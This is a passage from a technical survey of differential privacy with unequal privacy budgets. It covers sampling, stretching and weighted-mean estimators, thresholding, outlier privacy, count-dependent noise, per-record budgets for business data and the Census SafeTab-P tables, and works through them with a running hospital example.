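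In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012), Fleischer and Lyu instead assume that everyone knows how valuations are distributed among people with and without the condition. Nissim and colleagues object that the method fails if the analyst has these distributions wrong. For some data the problem may be small enough to ignore. *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* (2011) argues that the cost of losing privacy often has little to do with a person's film ratings, but makes an exception for medical data.

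Cyffers and Ziani describe Chaudhuri and Courtade's paper as the first breakthrough on correlated demand in more than a decade. The paper uses add/remove neighbours and treats each person's data and budget together as the secret record. Its mechanisms work without a model of how budgets and data are related. Suppose an attacker knows every record except at most one, and must decide whether there is no other patient, one with HIV, or one without. With budgets of 0.1 and 1, no method can be right more than 44% of the time in all three cases. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the limit would be 58% if both budgets were 1.

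Chaudhuri and Courtade avoid the earlier impossibility results by giving up worst-case accuracy. They prove that no mechanism of this kind can give an unbiased estimate in general. If a person may demand a budget of 0, the output must have the same distribution with and without that person, so even a count of the records cannot be right on average in both cases.

A weighted average shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have HIV and the hospital weights each patient by budget. The patients with HIV contribute 100 × 0.1 = 10 to a total weight of 9,910, so the published rate is about 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. More patients would reduce the noise but not this bias. In general, the bias is the covariance between data and weight, divided by the average weight. Giving everyone the same weight removes the bias, but then the strictest budget determines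 the noise for everybody.

No public dataset links people's data to their privacy demands, so Chaudhuri and Courtade had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate some. In about 2,200 invented pairs of body weight and budget, the two had a correlation of −0.84, meaning heavier people tended to ask for more protection. The errors of four of the five methods tested stopped shrinking as the sample grew. The fifth method, whose error kept falling, included each person's data with a probability that depended on their budget, but treated everyone with a budget of 0.5 or more alike, which probably limited the bias. On 3,000 invented pairs of education level and budget, no method's error vanished. These results depend on how strongly GPT-4o linked weight and education to privacy demands, and real patients may differ.

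A uniform budget can also bias the estimate. Chaudhuri and Courtade note that people who want more protection than the budget offers may refuse to take part, which leaves them out completely.

### Who may see the budgets

The early papers disagreed about whether budgets should be public, and Boenisch and colleagues argue for keeping them confidential. Only the party that trains the model needs to know them, and it already has the data. Others see only the finished model, and there is evidence, which Boenisch and colleagues cite, that people who can only query a model cannot practically work out its privacy guarantees. They suggest that if somebody needs the budgets, noise should be added so that the release has its own differential privacy guarantee.

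Keeping the list confidential is sensible, but it does not limit what the model reveals about the budgets. The training method also derives its sampling rates and noise from the size of each group. An outsider needs these settings to check the promised ε, but they reveal something about the size of the strict group. A hospital that publishes these settings should treat group sizes as public or estimate them with noise first.

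The hospital can publish the rule that patients with HIV get 0.1 and everyone else gets 1, which is less dangerous than publishing a list of who has which budget. *Hybrid-PDP* applies this idea to budgets that people choose. For each possible person, the data holder publishes a set of imaginary copies, such as 1,000 copies with budgets from 0.001 to 1.000. Only the copy with the person's real budget goes into the private data, and outsiders do not know which.

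This hides each copy's presence at that copy's own budget. If an attacker already knows that the person is in the data, the budget for distinguishing the copy with budget 0.1 from the one with budget 1 is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, as it was for the diagnosis. The copies make a chosen budget part of the record, but they hide it no better than add/remove neighbours do.

People could also add noise to their own data before sending it, and never tell anyone how much they added. Chaudhuri and Courtade reject this because the server could not distinguish useful data from data that are almost pure noise.

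### People in several groups

The definition requires groups that do not overlap, but a 15-year-old with HIV may belong to both an HIV group with budget 0.1 and a group of minors with budget 0.5. The hospital can make a separate group for each combination and give it the smallest budget of the groups involved. Her budget is then 0.1, which satisfies both guarantees. Giving each combination a different budget would be riskier, because a leaked budget would reveal the whole combination.

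The hospital also has to keep this promise across all its publications. Suppose it publishes a count of patients with HIV at 0.1 and a count of minors at 0.5. The girl is in both, so her total privacy loss is 0.6. To bring it down to 0.1, the hospital could count her as half a patient in the first table and a tenth of a patient in the second, so that each table adds 0.05 to her total. Both tables would then undercount minors with HIV.

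### People with many records

When everyone has the same budget, protecting all of a person's records together also protects each one separately. This stops being true when budgets differ. *Hybrid-PDP* uses the example of a bank, where a coffee purchase may need less protection than a large cash deposit and each customer also has a budget. If a customer has a budget of 0.2 and three transactions with budgets of 0.1 each, fully using the transaction budgets would total 0.3, exceeding the customer's budget. Conversely, a customer-level guarantee of 1 is too weak for a deposit that needs 0.01.

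*Hybrid-PDP* enforces both limits by removing records. If it kept each customer's transactions in an arbitrary fixed order until their budgets used up the customer's own budget, one new transaction with a budget of 1, placed first, could push out 100 others with budgets of 0.01. Keeping the strictest transactions first prevents this, since adding one transaction then changes at most two of the records kept, but the effect can still exceed the new transaction's budget. For example, if a customer with a budget of 1 has one transaction with a budget of 1, adding a deposit with a budget of 0.01 pushes the first transaction out. Both records have changed, so the deposit's presence could affect the result by as much as a budget of 1.01 allows.

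The final version chooses a threshold τ, drops every record with a budget below it, and treats all the others as if their budget were τ. It keeps as many of each customer's records as the customer's budget can cover at τ each. An ordinary mechanism then runs on the remaining records with a budget of τ/4. The budget is halved once because two records can change at once, and again to allow for choosing τ privately. For counts, sums and maxima, the error was on average 16.56 times smaller than that of the best alternative in each setting, with a median of 6.61 times.

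The experiments drew customers' budgets at random, so they provide little evidence about cases where strict customers have unusual data. Those cases matter because the method can drop the strictest records. The theorem limits how many it drops, but the limit is loose. If the strictest budget in the data is 0.01 and budgets may range from 0.001 to 1, the limit is about 41,000 dropped records at a 10% failure rate. A hospital with 10,000 patients gets no protection from this limit, and 100 patients with HIV could disappear from its results.

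*Hybrid-PDP* also assumes that each record belongs to one person. It leaves for future work the records that several people share, such as a joint bank account or a birth record, which concerns both mother and child.

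## Estimating an average when budgets differ

Suppose the hospital asks 1,000 of its patients whether they have ever put off an appointment, and wants to publish the share who say yes. Of these, 900 have a budget of 1 and 100 have a budget of 0.1. The hospital fixes the budgets in advance and treats them as public, because under the collapse result it could otherwise gain almost nothing from the larger ones. Running an ordinary mechanism at 0.1 for everybody would leave most of the lenient group's budget unused. To use more of it, the hospital has to limit how much the strict patients can affect the result.

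### Sampling and stretching

The sampling mechanism, which Jorgensen and colleagues proposed, leaves out strict records at random. The hospital picks a threshold t between the smallest and the largest budget. It keeps every record with a budget of at least t, and keeps each other record i with probability

π_i = (e^ε_i − 1)/(e^t − 1).

It then runs any ordinary private algorithm with budget t on the remaining records. With t = 1, the record of each patient with the strict budget has a 6.1% chance of being kept.

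This protects a strict patient because her record makes any output at most e^ε_i times more likely. With probability 1 − π_i the mechanism drops the record, and the output has the same distribution as if she had never been a patient. With probability π_i it keeps the record, which makes any output at most e^t times more likely. On average the factor is at most 1 − π_i + π_i·e^t, which equals e^ε_i. The bound in the other direction also holds, with slack.

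The private algorithm can compute anything from a count to a regression, but leaving people out of the sample distorts the result. Jorgensen and colleagues give an example with 200 people, of whom 130 have a budget of 0.1 and 70 have a budget of 1. One person in ten has the property to be counted, so the true count is 20, including 13 people with the stricter budget of 0.1. With t = 1, the sample includes on average 0.8 of those 13, and the mean squared error is about 152. With t = 0.2, the sample includes almost half of them and the algorithm adds more noise, and the mean squared error falls to about 100. The estimate is still off by about 10. Counting each sampled person from the stricter group 16 times would correct the average at t = 1, but one person could then change the count by 16, and the noise would have to grow to match.

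The best t depends on the data, so choosing it can leak information. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest setting t to the largest or the average budget.

They also adapted the exponential mechanism, a standard method that picks an answer at random but favours answers that are nearly right. For each possible answer, their version finds the set of records with the smallest total budget that would have to change to make that answer true. It publishes the answer with a probability proportional to exp(−total budget/2). Suppose five patients waited 3, 5, 6, 9 and 11 days, with budgets of 0.1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 1. The median is 6. Changing the 3 could make the median 9, for a total budget of 0.1. Making the median 5 would require changing records with a total budget of at least 0.5. The mechanism therefore publishes 9 about 95% as often as 6, but 5 only 78% as often. If changing one record with a small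 budget could make an answer true, the mechanism publishes that answer almost as often as the true one, which hides the record.

In the stretching mechanism of Alaggan and colleagues, every record takes part, but those with smaller budgets count for less. Each item i has a weight v_i, which gives it a budget of ε·v_i. The program shrinks the item's value until it can change the result by at most v_i times the usual sensitivity, then computes the result and adds ordinary Laplace noise for budget ε. For a sum, this means multiplying each value by its weight, so a yes from a strict patient with weight 0.1 counts as 0.1.

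If all 1,000 patients say yes, the stretched sum is 910, a distortion of 90. Alaggan and colleagues prove a general bound on this distortion, which depends on the smallest shrinking factor, the size of the data and how steeply the function changes. Here the bound is 900, because it applies the smallest factor to every record.

Jorgensen and colleagues point out that stretching cannot handle medians and has no effect on a count of non-zero values, since a non-zero value multiplied by 0.1 is still not zero. Cummings and Durfee (2019) give a more general approach in *Individual Sensitivity Preprocessing for Data Privacy*. They define individual sensitivity as the most that one particular person's data can change a function, and replace the function with a similar one that keeps each person's sensitivity within a chosen limit. Their procedure starts from the empty dataset, adds records one at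 a time, and at each step picks the value closest to the original function that stays within the limits. The worst error this introduces is at most twice the smallest possible. In general the procedure takes exponential time. Cummings and Durfee found fast versions for means and medians, but only when everyone has the same limit.

### Weights and saturation

Stretching would make the hospital's average too low even if strict and lenient patients gave the same answers, because it divides a total of at most 910 by 1,000. Dividing by 910 fixes this, and the result is a weighted mean:

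estimate = Σ w_i·x_i + Z.

The weights w_i add up to 1, and Z is Laplace noise with scale η. If the hospital codes yes as ½ and no as −½, changing patient i's answer moves the estimate by at most w_i, and her privacy loss is at most w_i/η. To keep its promise to everybody, the hospital needs

η ≥ max_i w_i/ε_i.

If the answers are independent draws from one distribution, the mean squared error is at most

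¼·Σ w_i² + 2η².

The first term is the sampling error, which would exist even without privacy and is smallest when all the weights are equal. The second term comes from the noise and is smallest when the weights are proportional to the budgets.

Weighting people's answers in proportion to their privacy budgets can give a large error. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* (Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade, 2023) gives an example in which 999 people have a budget of 0.1 and one person has no privacy requirement. Proportional weighting would use only that person's answer, and its worst-case error of ¼ is no better than always publishing zero. With the best weights, the error is about 0.00045.

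The best weights are proportional to the budgets up to a cap τ:

w_i = min(ε_i, τ)/Σ_j min(ε_j, τ), with η = 1/Σ_j min(ε_j, τ).

If n₁ people have the strict budget ε₁ and everyone else has the same larger one, the cap is

τ = ε₁ + 8/(n₁·ε₁).

For the hospital this is 0.1 + 8/(100 × 0.1) = 0.9. Any budget beyond 0.9 goes unused, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call saturation. Giving the lenient patients more weight would reduce the noise slightly, but it would increase the sampling error by more, because the estimate would depend more heavily on only some of the answers. The lenient patients therefore get a stronger guarantee than they had accepted, 0.9 instead of 1, and the estimate is no less accurate.

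The cap does not depend on how many lenient people there are, and it falls as the strict group grows. In another example from the same paper, 1,000 people have a budget of 0.1 and everyone else has a budget between 0.5 and infinity. The people in the second group all get a guarantee of 0.18. Even records that are already public get no more weight than records with a budget of 0.18.

Chaudhuri and Courtade, in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy*, proved that with two budgets no other method, weighted or not, can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. They take two populations whose averages differ slightly and show that any method that respects the budgets must produce similar outputs for both. Chaudhuri and colleagues extended the result to any budget vector. The constant in their proof is 226,816, and although their simulations suggest that the true one is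 far smaller, the theorem does not rule out a method with half the error. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, little improvement is possible, because the error is 0.000274 with the best weights and would be 0.00025 for a plain average with no privacy protection.

In a simulation by Chaudhuri and colleagues, 1,000 people had budgets ranging from about 0.02 to 7.4. Compared with the best weights, using the strictest budget for everyone gave nearly 70 times the error, and the sampling mechanism with t set to the largest budget gave about 16 times the error. They did not test the simpler option of leaving out the people with the strictest budgets and using one budget for the rest.

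### Dropping everyone below a threshold

Jorgensen and colleagues had used that option as a baseline in 2015, and Cyffers and Ziani worked out how close it comes to the best weights. Their thresholding estimator picks a budget t, drops everybody whose budget is smaller, averages the other n_t answers and adds Laplace noise for budget t. Its mean squared error is at most

1/(4·n_t) + 2/(t·n_t)²,

and the hospital can choose the t that makes this smallest.

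With t = 0.1, the hospital keeps all 1,000 answers. The sampling error is 0.00025 and the noise adds 0.0002, for a total of 0.00045. With t = 1, it drops the 100 strict patients, which raises the sampling error to 0.000278 but cuts the noise to 0.000002, for a total of 0.00028. Nearly all of the possible improvement comes from this step, because the strict patients' budget no longer determines the noise for everyone. The best separate weights lower the total only about 2% further, to 0.000274.

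Cyffers and Ziani prove that when some of the data are private, all with the same budget, and the rest are public, thresholding has at most twice the error of the best weighted estimator. Let a be the error from the private data alone and b the error from the public data alone. The best weighted estimator has error ab/(a + b), which is at least half the smaller of a and b, and thresholding's error is never more than the smaller of the two. The ratio of thresholding's error to the best estimator's is close to 2 only when the private and public data are about equally useful. In their example, 10,000 private records with a budget of 0.001 are about as useful as 12 public ones, and the ratio is 1.95. With 120 public records it would be 1.10.

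With two finite budgets, the error of thresholding is at most four times as large as the error of the best weights. The noise in a weighted mean depends on the sum of the budgets it can use, and thresholding can use at least half of that sum. At worst this doubles the scale of the noise, which quadruples the squared error. Cyffers and Ziani give a two-person example in which the ratio exceeds 2, but both errors are above 1 for a number known to lie between −½ and ½, so neither estimate is useful. The gap can matter in practice, though. Suppose 9,000 patients have a budget of 0.003 and 1,000 have 0.03. Thresholding can use a total budget of 30 with either threshold, and its error is about 0.0022. The best weights use a total of 57 and have an error of about 0.0007.

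The gap can be larger with more budgets. Suppose one person has a budget of 1, two people have ½, four have ¼, and so on for m levels. Thresholding can use a total budget of less than 2 wherever the threshold lies, while a weighted mean can use all m levels, for a total of m. The error of thresholding is then at least m²/5 times that of the weighted mean. Cyffers and Ziani prove that for n people and m budgets, this ratio is never more than the smaller of (1 + log₂ n)² and m², so their example is within a factor of 5 of the worst case. With ten levels, the example has 1,023 people and a ratio of at least 20, but the error of thresholding is again too large for its estimate to be useful. If every level had a hundred times as many people, both estimates would be useful and the ratio would be about 4.4.

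Thresholding is also easier to explain to patients and to audit, because everyone whose answer it uses has the same guarantee. The patients it drops have perfect privacy, since their answers don't affect the result. Cyffers and Ziani conjecture that separate budgets also add little for tasks other than averaging, but their proofs cover only Laplace noise and a single average. For harder tasks, even linear regression, nobody knows the best possible method to compare with. In model training, where sampling and clipping replace the weights, experiments have to settle the question.

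### What the average leaves out

All these error formulas assume that every patient's answer comes from the same distribution, whatever the patient's budget. If that is true, the hospital can drop the patients with strict budgets without changing what the estimate measures. The assumption is often doubtful because, as *INO-SGD* (2026) notes, people with stigmatised diseases tend to want stronger privacy.

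The strict patients are a tenth of the hospital's 1,000, but under the best weights they have a total weight of 10 out of 820, or 1.2%. Suppose 70% of them have put off an appointment and only 50% of the others have. The true share is 52%. The weighted mean comes out at 50.2% on average, and thresholding at 50%. This difference of 20 percentage points between the groups is a difference of 0.2 on the scale of the error formulas, so the errors become roughly:

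| Method | Weight of strict patients | Error if the groups are alike | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.1 for everyone | 10% | 0.00045 | 0 | 0.00045 |
| Best weights | 1.2% | 0.00027 | 0.00031 | 0.00058 |
| Thresholding | 0% | 0.00028 | 0.00040 | 0.00068 |

The squared bias of the best weights alone is larger here than their total error was when the groups were alike. The single strict budget is now the most accurate, and it beats the best weights whenever the two groups differ by more than about 15 points.

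The case for separate budgets is weaker still if the hospital asks all 10,000 of its patients, a tenth of them strict as before. The squared error from sampling shrinks in proportion to the number of people, while that from the noise shrinks in proportion to the square of that number. At a budget of 0.1 the two are equal at 800 people, and the noise matters less as the number grows. With 10,000 patients, the total is 0.000027 if everyone has a budget of 0.1 and 0.000026 with the best weights. Thresholding would keep everybody. The strict patients' weight under the best weights rises to 5.8%, but if the groups differ by 20 points, the squared bias is 0.00007, more than twice the rest of the error. The hospital would risk this bias to reduce the error by 3%.

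Chaudhuri and Courtade (2024), in *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated*, drop the assumption that the groups are alike. They measure the error against the average of the people actually in the data, and suppose that an adversary who knows the budgets picks everyone's answers. Up to constant factors, the squared error of a private average is then at most

(Σ |w_i − 1/n|)² + ln²(1/β)·(max_i w_i/ε_i)²,

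where β is the chance that the error is larger than this. The first term is the bias from unequal weights. To see how much the assumption matters, suppose half the people have no privacy demands and the other half have a budget of practically zero. If everyone's data come from the same distribution, the error falls with the number of people as it would without privacy, because the first half is enough. If the two halves may differ, the error stays the same size however many people there are, since the output can reveal practically nothing about the second half.

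If the hospital took this bound at face value with β = 5%, it would give its 100 strict patients 9.8% of the weight, almost their full share. However, the method that Chaudhuri and Courtade recommend after their experiments sets the weights in proportion to 1 − e^−ε, whether or not budgets and data are related, and would give the same patients 1.6%. It did well on the datasets they tried, but at this hospital it would have nearly the same bias as the best weights.

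Under-representation can also worsen the service that strict users receive. Alaggan and colleagues tested stretching on a system that matches users who have similar bookmarks or news preferences. They hid a tenth of each user's items and measured how many of these turned up among the user's closest matches. Users who shrank many of their items got worse matches than users who shrank none. As the share of such users rose from 20% to 80%, the success rate for the more open groups fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. The budgets were random, so unusual preferences don't explain why the strict users did worse.

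The hospital could avoid the bias by estimating each group's average separately and weighting the two by their shares of the population. The lenient group's average has an error of 0.00028 and the strict group's has an error of 0.0225. With weights of 90% and 10%, the combined estimate has an error of 0.00045, the same as with a budget of 0.1 for everyone. Correcting the bias this way loses all the accuracy gained from the larger budget in the overall average, although the hospital also gets an accurate figure for the lenient group.

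*PLDP-IDS* (2026) describes a method meant to keep some of the gain for data streams in which people add noise to their own data before sending it. For each group, the method blends the group's own estimate with those of more lenient groups, giving less weight to groups that seem to differ from it. It then combines the results by population share. When budgets and data were strongly related, the method was 4.3 to 5.1 times as accurate as a version without the blending or a schedule tailored to each group. A method like this has to use the noisy data to estimate how much the groups differ. At the hospital, the strict group's average would typically be off by about 15 points, so a real difference of 20 points would be hard to tell from noise.

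## Counting groups of different sizes

In the examples so far, the hospital fixed each patient's budget before looking at the data. In a table of counts, a patient's budget can instead depend on how many others share the same row. Suppose the hospital records one main diagnosis for each of its 10,000 patients and publishes the number of patients with each diagnosis. If every row gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5, every patient has ρ = 0.02. The average error in each row is about 4, which is 40% of a count of 10 but 0.4% of a count of 1,000.

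One could depart from this in either direction, by protecting people in small groups more because they have fewer others to hide among, or by protecting people in large groups more because large counts stay useful with more noise.

### Stronger protection for outliers

*Outlier Privacy* (Lui and Pass, 2015) protects the small groups. In its example, a company publishes a histogram of salaries. Its 100 managers all earn about the same, and far more than anyone else. If the company uses Laplace noise with budget ε, an attacker can look for the highest salary band with a noisy count of at least 50. This finds the managers' band with a probability of roughly 1 − e^(−50ε), which is over 99% at ε = 0.1. Differential privacy allows this because the result depends little on any single manager's record. If the company also splits each band by HIV status, the histogram will show whether the managers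 have an unusually high rate of HIV. Ordinary group privacy could hide all 100 managers, but it would need 100 times as much noise in every band.

Lui and Pass define outliers relative to the algorithm. Two records are equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the output distribution, which in a histogram means they fall in the same band. A record is a k-outlier if at most k records in the data, including itself, are equivalent to it. Outlier privacy gives every k-outlier a budget of ε(k), for some function ε(·) chosen in advance. The simplest version that protects everybody fixes one k and gives k-outliers a budget of ε/k and everyone else ε. Any k outliers then have a joint budget of at most ε.

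The algorithm for this version adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to every count. It then adds further noise with scale k/ε to each count whose noisy value is at most k + α/ε. The margin α/ε makes it very unlikely that a small count misses the second round of noise, and δ = e^(−α) accounts for the cases where one does. With ε = 1, k = 100 and α = 14, the cut-off is 114 and δ is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The noisy count of the hospital's 130 patients with hepatitis C is almost certain to be above the cut-off, so it will usually be within 3 of the truth. A disease with 40 patients gets noise with scale 100, which makes its count useless, but each of the 40 has a budget of 0.01, and together they have 0.4.

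The algorithm compares the noisy count with the cut-off because it cannot safely set the noise from the true count. If one person leaves a band, the count falls from k to k − 1 and the scale of the noise changes too. The ratio between the densities of two Laplace distributions with different scales is unbounded in the tails, so the change in scale reveals more than ε(k) allows. When the budget is meant to vary gradually with the count, Lui and Pass first compute a noisy version of the budget itself. They use part of the budget for this step and the rest for the noisy count.

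A drawback of outlier privacy is that the budgets for separate tables do not add up to a budget for the tables together. Suppose the hospital publishes one table by diagnosis and another by age band. A 15-year-old with high blood pressure may be one of 900 patients with that diagnosis and one of 300 minors, so she does not count as an outlier in either table. But if she is the only minor with high blood pressure, she is a 1-outlier for the two tables together, and neither table gave her the protection a 1-outlier should have.

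### A budget that shrinks as the group grows

Users of a table often care about relative error, for example whether a count is within 5% of the truth. The count for a group of 10,000 could then be off by 500, and that much noise should protect the group's members very well. Pujol and Desfontaines (2023), in *Open problem*, asked for a mechanism whose average error in each group is less than r times the group's size, and whose zCDP budget v(n) for a group of n people is as small as possible. The budget may depend only on the group's own size and must not increase with it.

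Pujol and Desfontaines suggested a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise to every count with a budget of ρ, then adds more Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of r times the noisy count. The second step does not use the data again, so everyone has a guarantee of ρ or better. With a standard deviation of 10 for the first noise (ρ = 0.005) and r = 0.3, a million simulated outputs for a group of about 10,000 looked like draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,995. If that were ordinary Gaussian noise, the group's ρ would fall to about 0.00000006. But the standard deviation of the second noise is random, and they could not prove any guarantee better than the original ρ.

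Fitzsimons answered their question in July 2026 with a different mechanism, which adds the noise on a logarithmic scale. It adds a constant c to the count, takes the logarithm, adds Gaussian noise and subtracts σ². It then reverses the logarithm, subtracts c, and replaces negative results with zero. If Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the published count is

max(0, (n + c) · exp(σZ − σ²) − c).

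One more person always changes the count by 1, but the change in the logarithm is about 1/n, which is smaller in a larger group. The formula for a Gaussian release, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), then gives the budget for telling n people from n − 1:

v(n) = ln²((n + c)/(n − 1 + c))/(2σ²) ≈ 1/(2σ²n²).

The average relative error from the noise is exactly 2Φ(σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Choosing σ so that this error equals r₀/(1 + c) keeps the average error at or below r₀ · n in every group with at least one member. Here r₀ is a design value slightly below the allowed error r.

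With c = 1 and r₀ = 0.1, σ is about 0.063. The last column of the table shows how often an attacker can correctly guess whether a given person is in the group, if the attacker knows every other record and starts out 50% sure that the person is in it.

| People in group | Average error at most | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 61 | 119 | practically always |
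| 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 78% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.013 | 0.85 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.00013 | 0.08 | 50.3% |

Groups of 80 or more have better protection than they had with the plain noise, which gave every patient ρ = 0.02. Smaller groups have worse protection, and the smallest have almost none. If the hospital has one patient with a certain disease, the published count will be close to 1, and if it has none, the count will be close to 0.

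Most of this weakness comes from the accuracy target, so a better mechanism could not remove it. A table with the same relative accuracy for every group must have very small absolute errors for tiny groups. Suppose the average error must be at most 0.1 both for an empty group and for a group of one. Then, whatever the mechanism, the published count is off by 0.5 or more at most 20% of the time. An attacker who guesses that the group is empty when the count is below 0.5, and that it has one member otherwise, is therefore right at least 80% of the time.

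Lowering the constant c strengthens protection for large groups and weakens it for small ones. With c = 0.1 instead of 1, ρ falls from 0.00013 to 0.00004 for a group of 1,000 but rises from 61 to 220 for a group of one. The published counts are slightly too low on average, because subtracting σ² minimises the average error but does not remove bias. A true count of 1,000 is published as about 998 on average. The shortfall is negligible in one row but accumulates when someone adds up many rows.

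Fitzsimons changes the original question to allow an average error of up to r for an empty group. The original requires an average error below r times the size of the group, which is impossible for an empty group because no error is below zero. Allowing an error of exactly zero does not help, because the table would have to show 0 for every empty group, and a positive count would then prove that somebody was in the group.

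### Why noise proportional to the count fails

A simpler idea is to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of r · n directly to the count. This gives an error of the right size. Fitzsimons notes that Azize had already found a term proportional to 1/n² for this mechanism in 2023, from the divergence in one direction. The divergence in the other direction is infinite at high orders, because neighbouring datasets have noise of different widths.

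For groups of n and n + 1 people, the divergence is finite only at orders below (n + 1)²/(2n + 1), which is about 5.8 for a group of 10 and about 51 for a group of 100. For an empty group, the noise has no width, so the divergence is infinite at every order. Since zCDP needs a bound at every order, the mechanism has no finite budget for any group. A guarantee could cover only the lower orders, but the cut-off would differ from group to group, which would make it harder to add up the losses over several tables. Working on the logarithmic scale avoids the problem because the noise there has the same width for every count.

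### The best possible rate

Fitzsimons also proved that no mechanism that meets the accuracy target can have a budget that falls faster than 1/n². The proof compares two group sizes that must be distinguishable in an accurate table. For example, if the allowed error is 10%, the groups can have 100 and 209 people, with a threshold of 144.6 between them. For the group of 100, the average error is at most 10, so the published count is above the threshold at most 22% of the time. For the group of 209, the average error is at most 20.9, so the count is at or below the threshold at most 32% of the time. The probability of a count at or below the threshold therefore differs by at least 45 percentage points between the two groups.

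Privacy limits this difference. The larger group has 109 more people, each with a budget of at most v(100), because the budget never rises with group size. By group privacy, the divergence between the two outputs, taken as the order approaches 1, is at most 109² · v(100). By Pinsker's inequality, which links divergence to differences in probability, a difference of 45 points requires a divergence of at least 2 · 0.45² = 0.405. So v(100) must be at least 0.405/109², or about 0.00003. If the group is ten times larger, the gap between the two sizes is also about ten times larger, so the bound is about a hundred times smaller.

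This bound is far below the 0.013 that the mechanism achieves with c = 1. A stronger version of the argument uses many possible values for the true count instead of two, and is based on how much information the output must contain about that count. For a group of 100, this raises the lower bound to about 0.00026. For very large groups and small allowed errors, the best version of the mechanism comes within a factor of three of the bound. Nobody knows where the true limit lies between the two.

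Nobody has analysed Pujol and Desfontaines's original mechanism either. Unlike Fitzsimons's, it gives even a patient who is alone in a row a guarantee of ρ. But it misses the accuracy target for small groups, because first-round noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides a count of 5. If somebody proved that its budget also falls for large groups, a hospital could guarantee every patient a minimum level of privacy and still give most patients much more.

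### The budget gives away the count

Publishing a budget that depends on the data reveals something about the data. With c = 1 and r₀ = 0.1, ρ is 0.01284 for a group of 99, 0.01259 for a group of 100 and 0.01234 for a group of 101. If the hospital told the patients in one row that their budget was 0.01259, anybody could work out that the row has exactly 100 patients, and the noise in the published count would no longer hide that number. For this reason, Pujol and Desfontaines say that the privacy loss of such a mechanism is itself a protected value.

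The hospital can publish the formula for v(n) and its settings, which do not depend on the data. Anyone can then use the formula and the noisy count to estimate the budget, which does not weaken privacy further because it uses only the published output. For a group of 100, this estimate will typically be off by about 10%. Patients can therefore find out roughly how well the table protected them, but only after the hospital has published it. Someone deciding whether to allow the use of her record cannot know whether she will be one of 10 patients or one of 1,000.

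### Per-record budgets for businesses

Business statistics raise a similar problem, except that the records differ in size instead of the groups. In a rural county, one hospital or large shop may provide most of the jobs. Hiding whether a firm with 10,000 employees is in the data would take enough noise to make the total useless, and capping each firm's contribution would leave out most of the jobs. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* uses a public policy function P that gives larger records larger privacy budgets, and so weaker protection. Each firm's value P(r) stays secret because it reveals the firm's size. A firm can still work out its own budget in advance, since the budget depends only on its own record.

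The paper's method, unit splitting, cuts each record into pieces no larger than a threshold, then runs an ordinary zCDP mechanism on the pieces. If a record in one piece has a budget of ρ, then by group privacy a record in k pieces has a budget of k²ρ. The threshold can differ between industries. For example, if the payroll threshold for mining is $5 million, a mine with a payroll of $10 million is cut in two and has a budget of 4ρ. If the threshold is $10 million, the mine's budget is ρ, but the total payroll for mining gets twice as much noise.

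The square makes this method unsuitable for very uneven data. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso et al., 2024) uses the example of a list of firms with between 5 and 10,000 employees and a threshold of 10. With ρ = 1, a firm with 30 employees has a budget of 9, and the largest firm has a budget of a million.

Finley and colleagues propose two kinds of mechanism whose budgets grow much more slowly. One transforms the total, adds Gaussian noise and reverses the transformation. Fitzsimons's mechanism is a special case of this. With a logarithm, c = 1 and σ = 2, the firm with 5 employees has a budget of 0.4, and the firm with 10,000 has 10.6. (Finley and colleagues print 1.6 for the largest firm, but their formula gives 10.6.) However, by their variance formula, the standard deviation of the published total would be about seven times the total itself. Reducing it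 to 10% of the total would take σ = 0.1, which would give even the firm with 5 employees a budget of 160.

That figure is so high because a policy function has to hold for every possible dataset, including one that contains little besides the small firm. The actual list has 10,070 employees, so removing the small firm hardly changes the logarithm, and its actual loss at σ = 0.1 would be about 0.00001. Fitzsimons's budget uses the actual count, so it can be small for large groups, but nobody can look it up in advance. A per-record policy can be looked up in advance, but it can be much higher than the actual loss because it has to cover the worst case.

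The other kind of mechanism adds noise directly to the total, from a distribution with fatter tails than the Gaussian. When a large firm leaves the data, the output distribution shifts a long way, but fat tails still overlap after the shift. Finley and colleagues prove that, for a suitable family of distributions, the ε for a record of size s is the drop in the logarithm of the noise density between 0 and s. For example, noise with a density proportional to (1 + |z|/50)⁻⁴ has a standard deviation of 50 and gives ε = 4 · ln(1 + s/50), which is 0.38 for a firm with 5 employees and 21 for a firm with 10,000. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give the small firm ρ = 0.005 and the large one ρ = 20,000. An ε of 21 is still a very weak guarantee, but the small firms have real protection and the total is accurate to well under 1%.

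### Race and tribal tables in the 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau had to handle groups of unequal size when it published detailed race and ethnicity tables from the 2020 Census. These tables cover nearly 1,500 groups, such as German, Nigerian or Navajo Nation, in areas ranging from the whole country to a neighbourhood. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm that protects the tables.

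The algorithm sorts the tables into eleven levels, each combining a type of area, such as counties, with either detailed groups or broad regional ones such as European. Each level has its own zCDP budget, which the Bureau set to reach a target margin of error. A margin of error of 11 means that the noise changes a count by at most 11 in 95% of cases.

| Groups | Areas | Margin of error | Budget of each level (ρ) |
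|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Nation; states | 3 | 2.134 |
| Detailed | Counties; census tracts; places; tribal areas | 11 | 0.159 |
| Regional | Nation; states; counties; census tracts; places | 50 | 0.008 |

The regional groups are larger and get much more noise, which is a coarse form of the trade-off that Pujol and Desfontaines describe. The Bureau fixed the budgets in advance for whole levels, so the budgets do not reveal any counts. Within a level, a group of 30 people gets the same noise as a group of 30,000.

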